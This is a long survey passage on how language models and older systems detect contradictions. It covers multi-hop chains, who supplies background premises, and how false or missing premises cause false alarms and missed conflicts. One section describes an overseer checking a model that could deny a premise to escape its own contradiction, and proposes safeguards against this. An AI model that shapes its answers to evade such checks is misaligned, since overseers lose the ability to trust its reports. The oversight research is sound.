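The researchers then added a contradiction to a chain of five rules by stating that X₂ was false. Since X₀ leads to X₂ in two steps, the premises were inconsistent, and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". All five smaller instruction-tuned models scored zero in 40 attempts each. The two larger ones gave the expected answer once in 640 combined attempts. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

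The correct answer in every test without a contradiction was "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100% on the chains and zero on the contradictions. The two larger instruction-tuned models scored almost exactly that. They also got every question right when the researchers added up to 128 irrelevant rules, but the answer there was always "True" as well. These results are therefore weak evidence that models can follow very long chains but can't recognise a contradiction two steps away.

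The prompt also didn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the premises conflicted. A model could have detected the contradiction and still answered "True", because the last symbol does follow from the rules. In classical logic, anything follows from inconsistent premises, so "True" isn't a logical error. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether a model detected the contradiction.

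The reasoning models' advantage is more informative, but it has several possible causes. They had up to 8,192 tokens to work through the rules, while the instruction-tuned models had 128. They may also have been more likely to treat "Indeterminate" as the answer for conflicting premises. Their scores also depended on where the contradiction appeared. One small DeepSeek model got 90% right when the contradiction came after the chain and 55% right when it came before, with two hops in both cases.

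Every contradiction in the experiment was two steps away, so we can learn little from it about how depth affects detection. The results do suggest that following a long chain isn't always hard when each rule has a fixed form and each symbol has one name.

### Limits on chaining through ordinary language

Facts expressed in ordinary language rarely form such neat chains. Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues (2019) studied this mathematically in *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*. They imagine a hidden graph of n concepts, with links between related ones. A checker sees only a graph of words, where each concept has λ names. This graph lacks some of the real links and contains some false ones. The checker may also confuse two meanings of a word, such as potato chips and computer chips.

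The task is to decide whether two concepts are d links apart in the hidden graph or not connected at all. The researchers prove that a simple search succeeds if d is small and there are few false links. Let q be the probability that two unrelated words appear to be linked, through either a false link or a confusion of meanings. No method can solve the problem reliably if both of these conditions hold, where c is a constant:

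q > c · log n / (λn)

d > log n

The reason is that false links act as shortcuts. Once there are enough of them, short paths connect almost every pair of words, so a real chain looks the same as an accidental one. In a simulation with 2,855 entities from a film database and three names for each, this happened when the probability of a false link was only about 1 in 10,000.

Khashabi and colleagues inferred that systems were very unlikely to get beyond a few hops when reasoning over text. Islam and colleagues' 128-step chains don't refute this, because each symbol in them had a single name and nearly all the distracting rules were unrelated to the chain. The theorem doesn't directly cover contradictions, but a checker faces the same problem when it links facts through names that may not refer to the same thing.

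### How many hops real claims need

Poor performance on long chains matters less if most real contradictions take only one or two hops. In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated how many hops it takes to verify sentences that language models write from source documents. They used GPT-4o to break each document into linked facts, find the facts relevant to each sentence, and count those in the largest connected group. The table compares sentences written for three ordinary tasks with artificial sentences that developers use to train fact-checkers.

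| Hops | Descriptions of data | News summaries | Answers to questions | Artificial training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 15.2% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 5 or more | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

About 75% to 84% of the real sentences needed only one or two hops, but the artificial data still contained far too few sentences that needed more. The figures may not apply to contradictions, because the researchers counted hops only for sentences that the documents supported. They also counted only facts found in the documents, so they would not have counted the premise that neighbouring places don't overlap, which the Moscow example needs.

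Lei and colleagues then trained three fact-checking models with additional multi-hop examples and compared them with earlier versions built on the same base models. Average balanced accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 74.4% to 75.4%, from 74.1% to 77.2% and from 75.5% to 76.7%. These are modest gains from single runs. The datasets also don't distinguish claims that contradict a document from claims that the document merely fails to support. Most of the new negative examples lacked a necessary fact rather than contradicting one, so the training may have done little to improve the detection of contradictions in particular.

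Another test in the paper checked whether the models were combining facts. The researchers took claims that needed at least two sentences of evidence and removed one of those sentences from the document. A model that relied on all the evidence should then have rejected the claim. Of the claims they had correctly accepted before the removal, the new models rejected only 45% to 54%, and the earlier versions rejected 34% to 38%. Multi-hop training helped, but about half of the new models' correct verdicts still didn't depend on having all the evidence. A model can therefore score well on multi-hop claims without combining all the facts they require.

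### Separating depth from length, topic and prompt

MAGIC comes closest to isolating the effect of depth, since each model judged single-hop and multi-hop conflicts built in the same way. But identification and localisation both fell as the texts grew longer, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the multi-hop design made some texts longer. They didn't compare single-hop and multi-hop conflicts in texts of the same length, so part of the 25-point difference may be due to length.

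Detection also varied by topic. Conflicts about the identity of someone's mother were among the easiest for the models to detect, while conflicts about fathers were among the hardest. A person has only one mother and one father, so the logic is the same in both cases, and the difference must come from something else, such as the people involved, the wording or chance. The models also did slightly better when they already knew the original facts, even though they were told to ignore what they knew.

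Asking two models to list each conflict with the sentences involved improved identification by up to 39% over asking a plain yes-or-no question. Reversing the order of the two texts made little difference to three of the four models tested, but raised Mixtral's score by 8.5 points.

Together, the tests show that the multi-hop conflicts researchers have built are harder for many models to detect. They don't support a general estimate of how much accuracy falls with each additional hop. Models also vary too much for that, and better reasoning can completely change the results, as o4-mini's performance on the fictional maps showed.

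A better experiment could adapt the chains of Islam and colleagues. Every prompt would contain the same 128 rules in random order, plus a statement that one symbol is false. Denying X₂ would create a contradiction two hops from the starting fact, and denying X₁₀₀ would create one 100 hops away, with almost no change in the text. Each prompt would also include instructions for what to answer if the premises conflict. Some prompts would deny a symbol outside the chain, to measure false alarms. A second version could replace the symbols with real claims and leave some of the links unstated. The researchers would first ask the model about each missing fact in a separate conversation. If it answered those questions correctly but detected fewer contradictions as the chain grew, the researchers could attribute the decline to depth with much more confidence.

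## Who supplies the background premises?

In the long chains of artificial rules, the prompt contained every premise the models needed. Ordinary answers about drugs, towns or deadlines don't come with a list of premises, so a checker has to get them elsewhere. The seven main sources differ in how easily a person can find out which premise led to a verdict.

| Supplier | How a premise gets in | Who can inspect it | Typical failure |
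|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | They rely on it when labelling a pair | Usually nobody, since datasets tend to keep only the label | Different annotators rely on different premises |
| The checker's own learned knowledge | The checker absorbs it in training | Nobody directly | The checker applies it without any sign that it is doubtful |
| Knowledge base | An editor enters it | Anyone with access | The entry is missing, or a program applies it to the wrong thing |
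| The web | A program counts how often people write certain phrases | Anyone can repeat the search, but nobody has stated a premise | People write too rarely, or too playfully, about the point |
| Domain expert | The expert writes it down or judges the pair | Mainly other experts | Experts are scarce and may leave out what seems obvious |
| Language model writing for a solver | The model writes it as a sentence or formula | Anyone who can read it | It sounds right but is false or too strong |
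| The model under check | It answers a question about the premise | The overseer | It can deny the premise |

### How much world knowledge should annotators use?

In the first RTE challenge, a text supports a hypothesis if a person reading it would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, given "common background knowledge". The organisers didn't specify which knowledge is common.

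In one pair from that challenge, the text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and the hypothesis is that its national language is Arabic. The official label is that the hypothesis follows. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that a reader has to add some knowledge about national languages, for example that countries typically have one. An annotator who adds this would presumably also judge that the text contradicts the claim that Yemen's national language is Turkish.

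Researchers soon disagreed about whether such inferences belonged in the task. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski summarise the dispute in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. In 2005, Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued that the task's definition should limit the role of world knowledge and distinguish between kinds of inference, such as what a sentence strictly implies and what a speaker merely suggests by choosing it. "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, but it would still be true if everybody had survived. Annotators who count the suggestion will say that the sentence contradicts "all the passengers survived", while others will call the two compatible.

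Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that annotation should feel natural to untrained people, and that programs should model the inferences people make in practice, including those a text only suggests. In the abstract of a talk that year, *Robust Textual Inference*, Manning (2006) described the task as drawing conclusions as a human would, "bringing to bear any necessary common sense knowledge". Both sides preferred the word "inference" to "entailment" because the task had moved so far from the logicians' sense of the word.

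Limiting world knowledge makes mistakes easier to interpret. Without a limit, if a program misses the conflict over Yemen's language, its developers can't tell whether it misread the sentence or lacked a fact about Yemen. But under a strict guideline, annotators must separate meaning from fact, which Quine doubted anyone could do. A strict guideline also excludes conflicts that users would want to know about. Someone comparing two medical reports doesn't care whether a contradiction depends on the meanings of words or on pharmacology.

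According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, researchers never formally settled the question but clearly moved towards Manning's position. One result is Bowman and colleagues' photo-caption corpus, whose annotators could use whatever they knew about the world.

For overseers, Manning seems right about which conflicts to include, but Zaenen and her colleagues were right to want to separate the sources of an inference. A guideline can do both by letting annotators use any knowledge and asking them to write down the premise they relied on. De Marneffe's guidelines partly did this by requiring a clear basis for each contradiction. But writing explanations takes time, and an annotator may write a tidy reason for a verdict that came from a vague impression.

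### Whose knowledge is common?

Korman and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the readers. In one of their examples, New Zealanders will infer "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" from "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga", but most other people have never heard of Tauranga. Korman and colleagues therefore define support relative to a group. A text supports a hypothesis relative to group G if a typical member of G who reads the text would be justified in inferring the hypothesis.

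The same definition works for contradictions if we replace the hypothesis with its denial. K contains whatever the members of G typically know, so two groups of annotators can label the same pair differently without either making a mistake. For New Zealanders, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" contradicts "Phil Rudd has never been to New Zealand", but for many other readers the right label is neutral.

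The word "justified" also affects the result. Korman and colleagues give the example of Charles, who is enjoying a relaxing bath. A reader would be justified in concluding that Charles doesn't have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, but almost nobody would think of it. A dataset that counted only the inferences readers make unprompted would leave out conflicts that any reader would accept once they saw the second claim.

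Another example from Korman and colleagues shows how their definition differs from the loose standard for contradictions. John enters a raffle with a million tickets. They say that a reader may infer that John probably lost, but not that he lost, because somebody has to win. Under the loose standard, two statements contradict each other if they are extremely unlikely to both be true. "John entered a million-ticket raffle" would therefore contradict "John won the raffle", and a checker would flag any honest report that someone entered and won a large raffle. Whoever writes a guideline has to decide whether a premise about probabilities is enough by itself to establish a contradiction.

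### When annotators disagree

Annotators from the same group can also disagree, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether these disagreements are just careless mistakes. They took 100 short sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 crowd workers. The workers used a slider, from definitely false to definitely true, to rate how likely the second sentence was given the first. Removing unreliable workers left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

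If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would scatter around a single value. The researchers held back ten of each pair's ratings and fitted the rest first with one bell curve, then with a mixture of as many curves as those ratings supported. They compared how well each predicted the held-back ratings. For most pairs, the mixture was no better. But about 20% of the pairs had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally improved the predictions. In these pairs, a sizeable minority of people consistently read the sentences differently from the rest.

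Some of the splits concerned word meanings, such as whether "swatting" something always means hitting it with force. Others concerned co-reference, or whether two descriptions could refer to the same scene. The study doesn't show how many splits came from each source.

In a second experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more of the text, even though they presumably had fewer gaps to fill. The researchers replaced a word in sentences from Wikipedia and showed raters only the original word and its replacement, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, raters who saw only "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one neither implied nor excluded the other. When raters saw a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group leaned towards contradiction and a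 smaller group towards neutral.

Longer texts are also more tiring to rate, which alone would increase the variance. But fatigue is less likely to split raters into separate clusters, and a measure of such splits nearly doubled from words to sentences (0.11 to 0.21), then barely changed for paragraphs (0.22). A plausible explanation is that extra text reminds different people of different facts, though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory.

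How researchers ask the question may matter too. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski turned the slider ratings into ordinary labels, the new majority label matched the original for only 65% to 79% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Some of the mismatches probably come from the cut-off points on the slider. But a checker that scores 90% against one set of labels could score much lower against labels from a different group of people.

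The researchers recommend testing models on the full spread of human judgments instead of the majority label. This would at least show an overseer which flags people are likely to dispute, but not why, since a 60–40 split could come from disagreement about a word's meaning, a fact, or whether two sentences describe the same boat.

### Premises inside a trained checker

A classifier trained on such labels gives a probability for each one. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found that its probabilities did not match the share of people who chose each label. They used only the pairs for which BERT's most probable label matched both the original label and the new majority. The gap between its probabilities and the human split was still 0.37 on their measure, when chance alone would have produced about 0.03.

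In one pair, people disagreed because it was unclear what an expression referred to. BERT gave its label with certainty, in effect resolving the co-reference with no indication that it was ambiguous. BERT's confidence mostly depended on which dataset a pair came from, and was high for nearly every pair of photo captions and low for nearly every pair from an RTE challenge.

An overseer can ask a current language model to state its premises, which wasn't possible with BERT. The stated premises may still differ from whatever produced the verdict. A simple test is to tell the model to assume a stated premise is false and judge the claims again. If the verdict stays the same, the model probably relied on something else or didn't follow the instruction.

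### Databases and experts

A knowledge base avoids this uncertainty because each premise is an entry that people can read. An editor can correct a wrong entry, and every later check will use the correction. Korman and colleagues mention a theorem prover that took its geographical facts from the CIA's factbook, so anyone who doubted one of its inferences could look up the fact.

Databases fail mainly because they are incomplete, as nobody compiles a list of opposites for every phrase. Shih, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Validating Contradiction in Texts Using Online Co-Mention Pattern Checking*, give the example of "Pakistan, an old enemy of India" and "Pakistan, a good friend of India". The descriptions are obvious opposites, but the researchers found hardly any trace of this in the available Chinese dictionaries and databases.

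Korman and colleagues also warn against giving a program too much background knowledge. Even if the program knows that Tauranga is in New Zealand, a search result that mentions only Tauranga doesn't answer a question about New Zealand for a reader who has never heard of the place. Large databases cause a different problem for contradiction checkers, because every new entry adds a name that the program can link to the wrong thing, as with the two Georgias. Even a true entry can then cause a false alarm.

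Domain experts can supply missing background premises and notice wrong ones. Korman and colleagues use the sentence "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green". A chemist recognises FeSO₄·7H₂O as the same compound, so "FeSO₄·7H₂O is white" contradicts the sentence. "FeSO₄ is white" doesn't, because FeSO₄ is the form without water, which is white. Someone who had looked up "ferrous sulfate" and found the formula FeSO₄ might well flag this second pair as a contradiction.

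Experts can supply premises by judging pairs of statements or by writing rules. Written rules are better for the overseer, who can reuse them and show them to a second expert. But experts often leave out what everyone in their field takes for granted, which a solver also needs. An overseer who isn't a chemist can read the rule about the compound's colour but can't easily tell whether it is right.

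### Counting phrases on the web

Shih and colleagues tried to get missing premises from the web instead of having people state them. They start from the pair "Lee wore a blue skirt" and "Lee wore blue pants", which seem to conflict because people don't usually wear a skirt and pants together. If Lee bought both, there is no conflict. People rarely write down the premise about wearing both, but their ordinary sentences conform to it, so they should often use "and" to join things that go together and use "or" more often for alternatives.

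The researchers built their method for Chinese, and it works only on pairs with a single important difference. For the pair about Lee, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Find the parts that differ, "skirt" (X) and "pants" (Y).
2. Join them with "and" and with "or", in both orders.
3. Search the web for each phrase together with the verb "wear", and count the pages.
4. Divide the higher count for each conjunction by the product of the counts for X and Y alone, each again searched with the verb.

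For "or", the result is:

AV(or) = max[pages("X or Y"), pages("Y or X")] / [pages(X) × pages(Y)]

The value for "and" has the same form. The program reports a contradiction if both of these conditions hold:

AV(or) > AV(and)

AV(or) > 5 × 10⁻¹⁵

Both values have the same denominator, so the first condition is met whenever the "or" phrase is more common than the "and" phrase. The second is meant to exclude unrelated words and synonyms, which people seldom join with either conjunction. It is a weak filter for most words. If X and Y each appear on 10 million pages, a single page with "X or Y" gives a value of 10⁻¹⁴, which passes. If each appears on 100 million pages, the pair needs more than 50 such pages to pass.

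Shih and colleagues chose the threshold using 113 invented word pairs, on which the method found 34 of 48 contradictions. They then added the method to their existing checker and tested both versions on suitable pairs from a Chinese competition. The 83 test pairs included 26 contradictions, of which the checker found 4 without the method and 11 with it. Its precision also rose, from 44% (4 of 9 flags) to 58% (11 of 19).

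As expected, the gain was largest among development pairs that the researchers had classed as needing background knowledge, where the checker found 11 of 19 contradictions instead of 7. Their counts don't support their conclusion that the method solves most of the problems caused by missing background knowledge, because 8 of the 19 remained undetected, as did 10 of 15 that needed general inference. The method didn't help with antonyms, where the checker still found 1 of 10.

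Finding the parts that differ was one weak point. On 82 development pairs, the method found 16 of 27 contradictions when people had marked those parts and 9 when a program marked them. The search could also mislead the checker. People write "feel or think" and "dad or father", although the words in each phrase are compatible, and they write "beautiful and ugly" for effect. Searches for longer phrases often returned nothing, so the program dropped the verb and searched again, which removes the difference between wearing a skirt and buying one.

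Anyone can repeat such a search and read the pages, although the counts change as the web changes. But the search produces only counts and doesn't state a premise, so to explain a flag, someone still has to work out that the counts reflect a habit of dress.

### Premises written by a language model

A language model can write the missing premise as a sentence, which makes it much easier to discuss than a count. How well its premises match what people would supply is the subject of a comparison by De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. They ran two models from 2024, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, on 30 short texts. Half described social situations and half came from a test of everyday cause and effect. Their system prompts the model to do the following:

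1. List the people and things in the text.
2. Write the stated facts as triplets of subject, relation and object.
3. Write the implied facts in the same form, including what must have happened before, what will happen next, and what people want, feel or are like.
4. Remove duplicates and challenge each implied fact, with a reason for every rejection.
5. Correct the rejected facts if possible and challenge them again, giving up after three rejections.
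6. Name the stated facts that support each surviving inference.
7. Put the events in order, comparing each pair in both directions and keeping the result only if the two answers agree.

The researchers then collected judgments from 205 students on the social texts and 75 crowd workers on the others. Mistral rejected 22.5% of the triplets from the social texts, while the human majority rejected 7.0%. The majority considered most of the triplets that Mistral rejected to be reasonable inferences. The rates were closer on the texts about cause and effect, at 14.8% for Mistral and 10.9% for the human majority.

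A contradiction checker may miss a conflict if the model rejects a sound premise, and may raise a false alarm if it accepts a bad one. Mistral accepted some inferences as deducible that people judged to be wrong. The published figures imply that these made up about 7% of the inferences it accepted from the social texts and about 10% of those from the other texts. If a tenth of premises are wrong and the errors are independent, a set of ten premises has about a 65% chance of containing at least one error.

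People also added many facts that the models had left out, particularly preconditions, consequences and attributes. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because each text had many human readers, whose additions were probably pooled. The difference is clearer for the order of events. On the social texts, the models found "no clear relation" between events in a third of the comparisons, while the human consensus did so in 6.7%. On the other texts, the consensus always chose an order, while the models abstained about 35% of the time. A checker that hasn't inferred the order of two events can't detect that a text puts them in the wrong order.

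The two models also supplied different premises. On the texts about cause and effect, 76% of Mistral's triplets had no counterpart among GPT-4o mini's, partly because Mistral wrote more triplets. The choice of model can therefore change K as much as the choice of annotators can. Thirty texts and two older models are too few to estimate general rates, and the study didn't test whether the premises helped to find contradictions.

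### How a false premise produces a contradiction

De Santis and colleagues' system stops once it has its facts. VeriCoT, Feng and colleagues' chain-of-thought checker, passes generated premises to a solver, where a small error can have a large effect. One example is a chain of reasoning about a Catholic nun called Maria.

The first step is "Maria is a nun". The source document states this, so the checker accepts the formula:

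Nun(maria)

The second step is "Maria has no husband":

¬MarriedNow(maria)

The solver can't derive this from the first formula, so the language model proposes two premises, that nuns have never married and that anyone who is married now has married at some time:

∀x (Nun(x) → ¬EverMarried(x))

∀x (MarriedNow(x) → EverMarried(x))

They are consistent with what the checker has accepted so far, so it keeps them, and the second step now follows. The third step, also from the document, is "Maria married in 1970":

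EverMarried(maria)

The solver reports a contradiction, but the claims don't contradict each other. Maria is a widow who became a nun after her husband died. The model needed only the premise that nuns aren't currently married, but it wrote a stronger one that is false.

VeriCoT's consistency test couldn't catch the mistake, because a false premise is often consistent with everything before it. The result also depends on the order of the steps. If Maria's marriage had appeared earlier in the chain, the checker would have rejected the false premise, and the model might then have proposed the weaker one.

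A person can still find the error because every premise is written down. The solver can list the formulas that produced the conflict, and most people who read "nuns have never married" will realize that a widow can become a nun. It helps to show the premise to somebody who hasn't seen the verdict and ask for exceptions. The reviewer can also ask whether a weaker premise would have supported the step.

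False premises can also come from reported speech. De Santis and colleagues use the example "Jordan heard Bob was looking for her". Jordan may have heard a false rumour, but a program that stores "Bob is looking for Jordan" as a fact will find a contradiction with any answer in which Bob was doing something else. In early experiments, models were only about 65% accurate at recognising whether a text asserted such a statement, so the researchers decided not to treat statements inside other statements as true on their own.

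### Asking the model under check

An overseer can also ask the model whose answers are in question. Call the claim that the patient took no acetaminophen A, the claim that the patient took paracetamol at noon B, and the premise that these are the same drug P. Given that both claims are about the same patient and period, the three can't all be true, so A and B together imply that P is false:

A ∧ B ⊨ ¬P

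If the overseer shows the model both answers and asks whether P is true, the model can remove the contradiction by denying P. The check is circular because it relies on the model for evidence against itself. Even a model that isn't deceptive may deny P, either because it lacks the information that the names are aliases or because it makes its new answer fit the earlier ones, as GPT-5.4 apparently did when it received all the questions about a deadline together. When a conflict depends on several premises, denying any one of them removes it.

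It is still useful to ask the model whether P is true, because the overseer then doesn't need to know any pharmacology. If the model says yes, it has made three statements that can't all be true, so at least one of them is an error. This holds even if P is false, because then P is the error. The model has also contradicted itself, whereas if the overseer had supplied P, the contradiction would show only that the two disagree, and the overseer may be the one who is wrong.

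A denial is also useful because it replaces a claim that is hard to check with one that is easy to check. It may be impossible to find out what the patient took at noon, but anyone with a pharmacy handbook can check whether acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug.

An overseer can also test what else follows from a denial. The model might say, in separate conversations, that the only active ingredient in Tylenol is acetaminophen, that the only one in Panadol is paracetamol, and that the two products have the same active ingredient. Together these answers imply P. To keep denying P without contradicting itself, the model would have to change at least one of them, and each change gives the overseer another chance to catch it. This doesn't work if the model has a stable false belief and answers every question accordingly, in which case the premise has to come from a source other than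 the model.

One safeguard is to settle the premises before anybody sees the answers. The overseer could ask for all the names of each common painkiller in one conversation, save the list, and then ask for the two summaries in separate conversations. Saving the list first prevents the model from adjusting it to protect its summaries. It also prevents the overseer from adjusting it after noticing two suspicious answers, when they may accept any premise that makes the answers conflict.

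Nobody can predict every premise the answers will require, but the questions help. A question about medication, for example, calls for a list of drug names. If an unexpected premise becomes necessary later, someone who hasn't seen the answers can judge whether it is true. When the overseer has to ask the model, it makes sense to mix the real question with similar ones that have a known answer, such as whether ibuprofen and paracetamol are the same drug. The model is then less likely to guess which premise matters, and the overseer will notice if it gives the same answer to every question.

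Having the model review its own premises is a poor substitute. In the study by De Santis and colleagues, each model criticised the inferences it had written. People who reviewed a sample of the inferences that GPT-4o mini had discarded from the social texts agreed with only half of its decisions. A second model can supply premises without a bias towards the first one's answers, but if both learned the same mistake from similar training data, it will approve the same false premise.

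## How does the choice of premises change what is flagged?

Under the strict standard, adding a premise to a checker's background set K can create a contradiction but never remove one. In the notation of classical logic, if K′ contains everything in K, then:

if K ∧ T ∧ H ⊨ ⊥, then K′ ∧ T ∧ H ⊨ ⊥

The sign ⊥ stands for a contradiction. The rule holds because adding a premise doesn't invalidate any derivation that uses only K, T and H.

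DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, shows how much a larger K can expose. Its ontology, the part that defines its categories, has few rules that could produce a conflict. *Enriching Ontologies with Disjointness Axioms using Large Language Models* (2024) counts only 23 explicit rules that two categories, such as fish and mammals, have no members in common. In *Serving DBpedia with DOLCE*, Paulheim and Gangemi (2015) linked DBpedia's categories to DOLCE-Zero, a general ontology with more basic categories. With this larger K, their program found errors affecting millions of DBpedia's statements, which had not changed.

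A larger K can also contradict itself. A solver then reports a contradiction for every pair of claims, since anything follows from inconsistent premises. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a small language model that avoided this error in a puzzle about an animal called Rockie. The model had added premises of its own, and the solver then rejected both "Rockie is a turtle" and its denial. The model tested the premises without either claim, found them inconsistent, and removed its additions. The solver then accepted both claims, and the model answered "Uncertain" because the puzzle never said that a rabbit can't be a turtle. Any checker that uses a solver should test K alone in this way before it compares claims.

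### Why more knowledge often removes flags

In practice, checkers with more knowledge often flag less, which seems to break the rule. The explanation is that they usually start with a false premise and replace it when they learn more. Take a checker that has no map and uses this default:

- Nobody was born in two places that have different names.

It flags "Mozart was born in Salzburg" and "Mozart was born in Austria". Now suppose that somebody adds a true premise:

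- Everyone born in Salzburg was born in Austria.

If K keeps the default that nobody was born in two places, the false alarm remains, and the checker also flags "Mozart was born in Salzburg" on its own, because that claim now implies that he was born in Austria too. To remove the flag, the default has to be replaced with a weaker rule, such as that nobody was born in two places that don't overlap. The new K then doesn't contain all of the old one, so the rule that adding premises never removes a contradiction doesn't apply.

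With the weaker rule, the checker can't flag Salzburg and Vienna without the premise that they don't overlap. If its map lacks one of the cities, it must either assume that they are separate, which risks a false alarm, or assume nothing, which risks missing a contradiction. The premise that Salzburg is in Austria also depends on the date. When Mozart was born in 1756, Salzburg was a separate state ruled by an archbishop, and it became Austrian only in the 19th century. A checker with a historical atlas could reasonably flag the pair Salzburg and Austria, which a checker with a modern map would accept.

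Some logics let a program withdraw a default when it leads to a conflict. The standard example concerns Richard Nixon, who was a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans aren't, the two facts about Nixon conflict. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning as a Temporal Activity* (2014) describes a procedure that keeps the inference from "Quaker" to "pacifist" and drops formulas on the Republican side. The two facts give no reason to prefer this choice to the opposite one. A program that resolves conflicts automatically therefore needs some ranking of its defaults, and the ranking affects what it flags.

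### Apparent contradictions on the web

Ritter and colleagues measured the harm caused by false defaults when they ran AuContraire on text from 117 million web pages. Another program, TextRunner, had already turned sentences into short statements such as "born in (Mozart, Salzburg)". AuContraire had to work out which relations were functional because it wasn't given a list.

AuContraire judged whether a relation was functional, meaning that it has only one right answer for each subject, by counting the answers that appeared on the pages. For Mozart's birthplace, Salzburg appeared 66 times, Germany three times and Vienna once, as we would expect if there is one right answer and a few errors. For places where Mozart lived, Vienna appeared 20 times, Prague 13 times and Salzburg five times. But a name shared by several people can make a functional relation look non-functional. The birthplaces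 of "John Adams", for example, were split among Braintree (12), Quincy (10) and Worcester (8). AuContraire therefore alternated between estimating how likely each relation was to be functional, giving less weight to ambiguous names, and how likely each name was to be ambiguous, giving less weight to non-functional relations. The estimates settled after five rounds.

Ritter and colleagues kept the 20 highest-scoring of the 1,000 most frequent relations, and 15 of them really were functional. They then collected statements with the same relation and subject but different values. They labelled a tenth of these groups by hand, leaving out any with more than 20 values because the name almost certainly belonged to several people. This gave 8,844 pairs that seemed to conflict. After reading the original sentences and consulting other sources when necessary, they judged only 110 (1.2%) to be genuine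 contradictions.

AuContraire used four kinds of knowledge to withdraw the default that different values conflict:

- **Synonyms.** Renal failure and kidney failure are the same cause of death.
- **Parts and wholes.** Salzburg is in Austria.
- **Types of value.** A person can be born in a city and "in" a year, so a place and a date don't compete.
- **Ambiguous names.** A John Sutherland born in 1827 and one born in 1878 may be grandfather and grandson.

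On the web pairs, at one setting, 62% of AuContraire's flags were correct and it found 19% of the 110 genuine contradictions, or about 21 contradictions with 13 false alarms. On an artificial set in which half the pairs were genuine contradictions, 92% of its flags were correct and it found 51% of the contradictions. If it had made errors at those same rates on the web pairs, it would have found about 56 contradictions but raised nearly 390 false alarms, so only about 13% of its flags would have been correct. It reached 62% on the web pairs only by flagging far fewer of them.

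The researchers examined AuContraire's false alarms at another setting, where precision was 48% and recall 29%. These rates imply about 35 false alarms. Ambiguous names caused 49% of them, missing facts about parts and wholes 34%, missing synonyms 14%, and errors by TextRunner 3%, so nearly all came from a wrong or missing background premise. This breakdown doesn't cover the roughly 78 contradictions that AuContraire missed.

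They also removed sources of knowledge one at a time, which tests the effect of K directly. Removing synonyms or facts about parts and wholes lowered performance, and removing types of value lowered it most. The loss from removing parts and wholes was fairly small, mainly because the source was poor. Its list of places covered only 41% of the locations in the data, and many entries matched a different place with the same name. Ritter and colleagues estimated that a complete list would improve AuContraire's overall performance (the area under its precision–recall curve) by about 40%.

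### What rarity does to precision

When genuine contradictions are rare, even an accurate checker will mostly raise false alarms. Let p be the share of pairs that are genuine contradictions, r the checker's recall and f the share of compatible pairs that it flags. Then:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If 120 of 10,000 pairs (1.2%) are contradictions, a checker with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate finds 108 of them and also flags 494 of the 9,880 compatible pairs. Of its 602 flags, 108 are correct, or about 18%. For half its flags to be correct at the same recall, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%.

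The 1.2% applies to pairs that already share a subject and a relation. Among pairs chosen at random from a large collection, the share must be far lower. But AuContraire's candidates included five relations that weren't functional, so a better list of relations would have raised the share. So the knowledge used to select the pairs matters as much as the knowledge used to judge them.

Newer checkers have the same problem. In the random sample of Wikipedia facts that Semnani and colleagues checked, CLAIRE wrongly flagged only about 3% of the facts with no known conflict, but these made up nearly half of all its flags.

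The causes are similar too. On their test set, all the systems that Semnani and colleagues tried often confused different things that share a name. CLAIRE also treated rounded figures as different and compared facts from different periods. It flagged the Japanese album title "DoriMusu 1" as conflicting with its English version, "Dreams 1". It could even flag two people's opposite beliefs as a contradiction, such as Alice's belief that the Earth is flat and Bob's belief that it is round. CLAIRE did best with both its tools, one for similar names and one for technical terms. Here again, extra knowledge helped partly by replacing a false default assumption. The assumption of a shared photo, which caused so many false alarms on RefNLI, is another such default.

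### The same pairs with and without extra premises

Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) ran the most direct experiment on language models in *Commonsense on Demand*. They took 2,000 pairs from the photo-caption corpus and 2,000 from ANLI, a harder set with longer texts that people wrote to fool NLI models. Two language models first labelled every pair without an added premise. In a separate run, each model wrote one premise that seemed necessary for understanding the pair, then labelled the pair with this premise in the prompt. The table shows the share of contradictory and neutral pairs that the models labelled correctly.

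| Model and test set | Contradictions, no premise | Contradictions, with premise | Neutral pairs, no premise | Neutral pairs, with premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, captions | 47.5% | 69.0% | 95.8% | 73.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ANLI | 63.9% | 76.0% | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, captions | 53.4% | 65.6% | 57.1% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ANLI | 63.3% | 65.8% | 51.4% | 36.9% |

The added premise helped both models find contradictions in both test sets, but in every case it made them worse at recognising neutral pairs. Not all the new errors on neutral pairs were false contradictions. In one, the text describes a woman helping a girl with an experiment. The model wrote that a mother typically helps her child, and concluded that the woman was the girl's mother. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the premises may not explain the whole change.

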